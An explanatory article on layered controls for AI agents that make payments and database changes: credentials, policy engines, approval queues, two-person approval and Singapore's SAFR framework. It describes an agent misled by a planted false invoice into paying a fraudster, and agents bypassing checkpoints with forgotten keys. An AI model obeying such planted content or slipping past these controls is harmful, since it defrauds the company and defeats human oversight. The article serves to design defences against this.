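Each mechanism stops only some failures, so most companies need to combine several. In the table, "executing system" means whatever makes the change, such as the executor or the bank. The ratings for engineering effort are rough estimates for a company with a few programmers.

| Mechanism | Who decides | What the executing system must trust | Failure it stops | Failure it leaves open | Added delay | Reviewer time | Engineering effort | Effects it suits |
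|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate credentials and network routes | an administrator, in advance | its own list of who may do what | the agent acts directly | the executor carries out a bad proposal | almost none | none | medium, for each kind of effect | every side effect |
| Policy engine | whoever writes the rules, in advance | the rules and the facts they use | actions outside the limits | harmful actions within the limits | under 0.2 seconds | none per action | low to medium | frequent actions with clear limits |
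| Approval queue | one reviewer | the queue's database and sign-in | actions that need a decision and haven't had one | careless approvals, changes after approval | minutes to days | one review | medium | occasional actions with serious effects |
| Confirmation transaction | one reviewer, for one exact change | the approval record and the approval screen | changes after approval, duplicate actions | a wrong change that the reviewer accepts | seconds, or a new approval if the facts have changed | one review, sometimes repeated | medium to high | payments, database changes |
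| Signed command | the holder of a private key | the key directory, the approver's device and screen | approvals forged in the database | a misleading screen, the approver's own mistake | seconds | one review | high | large payments, approvals that outsiders may dispute |
| Two-person approval | two people other than the requester | that the two accounts belong to different people | one person's mistake or dishonesty | shared mistakes, collusion | until the second person answers | two reviews | low, once there is a queue | the largest and least reversible actions |
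| Staged promotion gate | automated tests, then a reviewer | the pipeline and the origin of the artifact | faults that appear on a copy or in a small group | rare or late faults | hours to weeks | minutes to an hour per change | high at first, then low | code, data and configuration |

The other mechanisms are boundaries only if the control in the first row is in place. *Faramesh* (2026) describes a mandatory checkpoint that converts each action to a standard form, so that identical actions always get the same decision under the same policy and state. This lets an auditor replay an old decision. But a checkpoint can't prevent an agent from using a forgotten key to bypass it.

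A model reviewer isn't in the table because it should only hold actions back, not approve them.

### The supplier payment with all its layers

An attacker can redirect the supplier payment without stealing the bank credential. *Payment Execution Finality* (2026), an individual draft without IETF endorsement, describes attacks that use an agent's legitimate access, such as planting a false invoice where the agent will read it. The agent has signed in correctly and is allowed to pay, but its instruction names a different beneficiary. The draft compares this to business email compromise, in which a fraudulent email persuades an employee to pay a new account. Stronger sign-in for the agent wouldn't help, so the other layers have to establish who should receive the money.

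Suppose the 48,000 euros are among the company's ten largest payments that day, and it requires two managers to approve those. A sensible combination is:

| Layer | What it does | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Separate credential | lets the agent propose the payment but not make it | the false invoice leads the agent to pay the fraudster directly |
| Policy engine | checks the supplier, the amount and the age of the bank details | a hurried manager approves an account that someone entered yesterday |
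| Approval queue | stores the proposal until the managers answer or it expires | a restart loses the request, or a program treats silence as consent |
| Trusted display | shows the account and amount that the executor will use | the managers read the agent's description of a different payment |
| Two independent approvals | has one manager check the contract and the other the delivery | one manager's mistake or dishonesty is enough to send the money |
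| Confirmation transaction | rechecks the facts and pays once | the account changes after approval, or a lost reply leads to a second payment |
| Receipt | records the bank's reference number and the amount | nobody notices that the bank's records differ from the approval |

The managers spend about three minutes in total if each takes 90 seconds. The software adds a few seconds, so almost all the delay comes from waiting for the managers.

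The table leaves out signatures from the managers' own devices, which would protect the payment from an administrator who edits the approval records. If the same administrator can also change supplier records, he could still redirect money by entering a false account and waiting for the managers to approve a payment to it. The company should restrict access to supplier records before it builds a key directory.

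A fraud could still pass every layer if someone changed the supplier's account three weeks ago and put a forged contract in the archive. The 14-day rule would no longer apply, and the contract would match the false account. Calling the supplier on a number the company had before the change would provide evidence from outside the company's records.

### The migration with all its layers

For the migration, most of the evidence comes from running the script. If the agent had the production credential, it could skip the test on a copy of the real data, and the migration would lose 1,900 addresses.

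She then approves one commit with the test results and the plan, and the pipeline runs only that commit. If her approval covered only the main script, someone could still remove an address format from another file after she approved it. The pipeline also checks a signed attestation that the artifact came from the main branch and passed the test, so nobody can substitute a script built on a laptop. Just before copying the addresses, the pipeline repeats the count in production, because customers may have entered new formats since the backup.

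The gradual rollout tests the application, which might fail to read the new table even if every address is there. One approval is enough for these steps because the old column stays complete throughout.

Two engineers should approve the deletion of the column. One checks that no program still uses it, and the other restores a backup and confirms that it contains the addresses. If one engineer did both and was mistaken about which backup contained the column, the team might not notice until it needed the data.

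The whole process takes at least six weeks, nearly all of it waiting. The reviews might take two hours in total, far longer than reviewing the payment, but they depend less on the reviewers' attention because the pipeline has already counted the addresses.

### How many reviewers the company needs

Suppose the company's agents propose 2,000 writes a day (payments, record changes and other side effects) and each review takes 90 seconds. Reviewing all of them would take 50 hours a day, or about eight people reviewing for six and a half hours each. If the policy engine decides all but 140 of them, review takes 3.5 hours. A second review of the 10 largest adds 15 minutes.

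At 60 euros an hour, those 15 minutes cost 3,750 euros over 250 working days. The second review would pay for itself if it stopped one false payment of 48,000 euros every 12 years. A second review of all 140 would cost 52,500 euros a year, so it would have to stop more than one such payment a year to break even. This is a good reason to reserve two-person approval for the largest actions.

The policy engine now settles 1,860 proposals a day, and its rules may contain mistakes. Someone could check a random 20 of those decisions each day, which would take another half hour. If one in 100 decisions were wrong, these checks would have about a 63 percent chance of finding at least one mistake within five days. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times article by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, recommends that banks check human reviews in a similar way,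 by collecting evidence on whether each checkpoint catches serious problems, changes the proposed action or only adds delay.

The estimate depends heavily on the 90 seconds per review. At ten minutes each, the 140 reviews would take more than 23 hours a day.

### Human oversight as a share of running costs

Human oversight can cost more than the model. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that for a customer-service agent in banking, oversight accounts for 70 to 75 percent of variable run costs and tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) for 20 to 25 percent. McKinsey counts the agent's infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain it separately, as fixed costs.

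In another of McKinsey's examples, an agent that helps 2,500 new customers a year open accounts costs 10,000 to 15,000 dollars to run, and doubling the number of customers adds about 5,000. Variable costs for the first 2,500 are therefore also about 5,000 dollars, or a third to a half of the total. If oversight made up 70 to 75 percent of variable costs, it would account for roughly 23 to 38 percent of the total running cost.

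McKinsey also expects risk and other specialists to review 10 to 20 percent of customer onboarding runs, which would be 250 to 500 reviews here if each customer needed one run. Oversight would then cost about 7 to 15 dollars per review, enough for 7 to 15 minutes at 60 dollars an hour. This is only a rough check because it combines figures for different agents, but it suggests that 90 seconds may be too short for specialist reviews.

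McKinsey, which advises companies on deploying agents, recommends reducing the number of exceptions and simplifying reviews. Both changes would help the accounts department, as long as it checks what higher limits would allow before raising them to reduce exceptions. Showing the supplier's account next to the one in the contract could save more money in reviewer time than a cheaper model saves on tokens.

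### Sparing the user or requiring proof of a decision

Designers disagree about when to involve a person. In some designs, the system refuses the agent's action, the agent looks for a permitted way to do the task, and the user rarely gets a prompt. Claude Code's auto mode largely works this way. Other designs require proof that a particular person approved each action with serious consequences.

The best argument for asking users for fewer approvals is that hard limits work even when nobody is paying attention. TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, written by a technology executive at Extreme Networks, argues that frequent approvals become a ritual and that people should instead review whether the system stayed within its limits. In one example, an agent repairs a network fault at 2 a.m. within set limits, and an employee reads a full summary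 in the morning. In the other, an agent with looser constraints makes three further changes that nobody notices. The article gives no source for either story, but Anthropic's experiment supports its concern about approvals, since the testers refused far fewer dangerous commands than the reviewing model did.

Returning a refusal can also save work. If the agent learns that it may not delete a column but may rename one, it can prepare the safer change itself without interrupting an engineer.

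The best argument for requiring a person's approval is that a valid credential shows what an agent may do, but not that anyone wanted this particular action. IBM describes a system built with Auth0, which makes login software, and Yubico, which makes hardware security keys. A policy engine lets routine actions proceed. For riskier ones, Auth0 uses CIBA to send the details to an authorized person on a separate channel. The most serious actions also require that person to touch a security key, which a misled agent can't do. The person may also know something that isn't in any database, such as an agreement to withhold payment until the supplier replaces faulty goods.

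iProov (2026) makes a related argument about accountability. It says that if a chief executive's signature is on a contract, the company has to prove that the signature was forged, and that agents acting without proof of human intent reverse this situation. That is a vendor's account of the law, and the rules on disputed signatures vary between countries. A touch on a key, like any signature, also doesn't prove that the person read the request.

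All these companies have a commercial interest. Extreme Networks sells network automation, iProov sells identity verification, and IBM, Auth0 and Yubico sell parts of the approval system they recommend. Anthropic sells an agent that is more useful with fewer interruptions.

The two approaches are partly compatible. IBM's design lets routine actions run without a person, and the TechRadar article accepts that people should sometimes review individual actions. They conflict mainly over actions that are both frequent and serious. For those, the company should ask whether someone could still repair the damage after a review the next morning. An engineer can usually still restore a network setting at that point, but the company may not be able to recover a payment.

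If a rule forbids the supplier payment outright, the system should return a refusal to the agent, since no manager could approve the payment. If the rules require approval, the agent should see only that the proposal is pending, and a manager should decide.

### Singapore's framework for agents in finance

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, published the white paper *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR) on 3 July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*, MAS developed it with eight companies, including HSBC, JPMorganChase, Mastercard and Visa. MAS said it did so because agents act faster than people can practically intervene, according to its announcement, reproduced in Caproasia's *Singapore MAS, Financial Institutions & Fintechs Released White Paper on Safeguards* (2026).

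SAFR asks institutions to check and record every action an agent proposes before it runs. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes a "governance envelope", a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Four components use this record:

- Agent identity checks that the action comes from a registered agent.
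- The controls repository contains the rules, drawn from regulation, company policy, product terms and the user's own instructions.
- The disposition engine applies those rules and returns one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
- The audit log records every decision in a form that reveals tampering and allows only additions.

The envelope is like a proposal, and the controls repository and disposition engine together form a policy engine. "Escalate" sends the action to a person, while "observe" lets it proceed but flags it for monitoring. For the supplier payment, "observe" would be too weak, because the money would leave before anyone looked at the flag. Like any policy engine, this one should base its decisions on facts from the institution's own records, not on the agent's stated reason.

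Fintech News Singapore describes two ways to adopt the framework. An agent can produce the record itself before each action, or a gateway can intercept the calls that existing agents send to other systems. If the agent produces the record, the receiving system has to refuse calls that lack one, because the agent could otherwise skip the check. A gateway avoids changes to the agent but covers only the calls that pass through it.

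*Singapore*, by the advisory firm Charltons Quantum, compares SAFR's checkpoint to four-eyes approval (also called maker-checker) carried out at machine speed. The comparison is loose because applying a rule doesn't add a second person's judgment. An institution that wants a second person's judgment can require two-person approval whenever the outcome is "escalate".

SAFR isn't binding. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect, and that it doesn't anticipate future guidance. Charltons Quantum still advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about it, because MAS's earlier voluntary work on AI shaped its later supervision.

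A new phase of SAFR concerns bank customers' own agents. The Business Times' *Your AI agent could soon manage your money. What could go wrong?* reports that JPMorgan Chase and Citi have blocked or restricted outside agents' access to bank accounts. The Straits Times' *Don’t give AI agents your financial accounts login details, warns MAS chief* reports that MAS's managing director, Chia Der Jiun, announced a common "know your agent" protocol on 19 November. Through the protocol, a bank would learn who an agent represents, what authority and instructions it has, and how reliable it is.

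MAS also plans a test environment for corporate treasury, where companies set their agents' mandates and banks set the terms for accepting each instruction. If the example company's bank offered this, it could refuse a payment outside the mandate even when the request used the executor's credential.

### An order of adoption for a small team

A small team has little time to build software, so it should start with separate credentials and use the approval features its bank and code host already provide.

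1. Remove production passwords and bank logins from every machine the agent can use, separate the development database from the live one, and restore a backup to check that it works.
2. Let the agent prepare payments as drafts at the bank, with an identity that can't release or edit them. A manager then releases each payment in the bank's own app, so the team gets a separate executor and an approval screen without building either.
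3. Protect the main branch and require a reviewer for production deployments. If the code host's plan doesn't include this, a colleague can run the deployment with a credential that the agent can't access.
4. Set limits at the bank, such as a daily maximum and a list of permitted payees, and require two people to change them.
5. Build a policy engine and an approval queue only when the number of drafts becomes a burden. The executor then needs confirmation transactions from the start, because the bank's app no longer shows a manager every payment.

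The team can put off signed commands until it has to prove its approvals to outsiders. Even a team of three can adopt two-person approval early for deletions and the largest payments.

### An order of adoption for a bank

A bank usually has maker-checker procedures and protected keys already, but it also has many more systems and administrators. It should first list every way money can leave or records can change, and register each agent under its own identity. In The Business Times' *Ex-MAS chief Ravi Menon* (2026), Menon advises against giving agents standing access to anything where they could do irreversible damage. To follow that advice, the bank must move the credentials for such access to executors before any agent goes live.

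The bank can then run the policy engine alongside its existing approvals. Employees still decide on every proposal, and the engine only records the result its rules would have given. When the two differ, either a rule is faulty or an employee reviewed the proposal carelessly. Confirmation transactions should be in place by this stage, because the employees' approvals already trigger real payments.

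Next, the bank can let the engine approve narrow classes of action, such as small payments to established suppliers. Menon recommends that agents earn autonomy step by step, based on their record. After 300 consecutive proposals without an error, the true error rate could still be about 1 percent. Ruling out a rate of 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 error-free proposals, or more than four working weeks at 140 proposals a day.

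The agent may change during that time. McKinsey says deployed agents often need adjustments every couple of days, as models and business requirements change. A clean record is also weak evidence of how the agent would respond to an attacker. The bank should therefore base each limit on the loss it could bear if the agent failed completely, and use the record only to decide whether to allow automatic approval at all.

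The next step is to add signatures from approvers' own devices for the largest transfers. The bank should give customers' agents access last, once it can verify whom an agent represents and what that customer has authorized.
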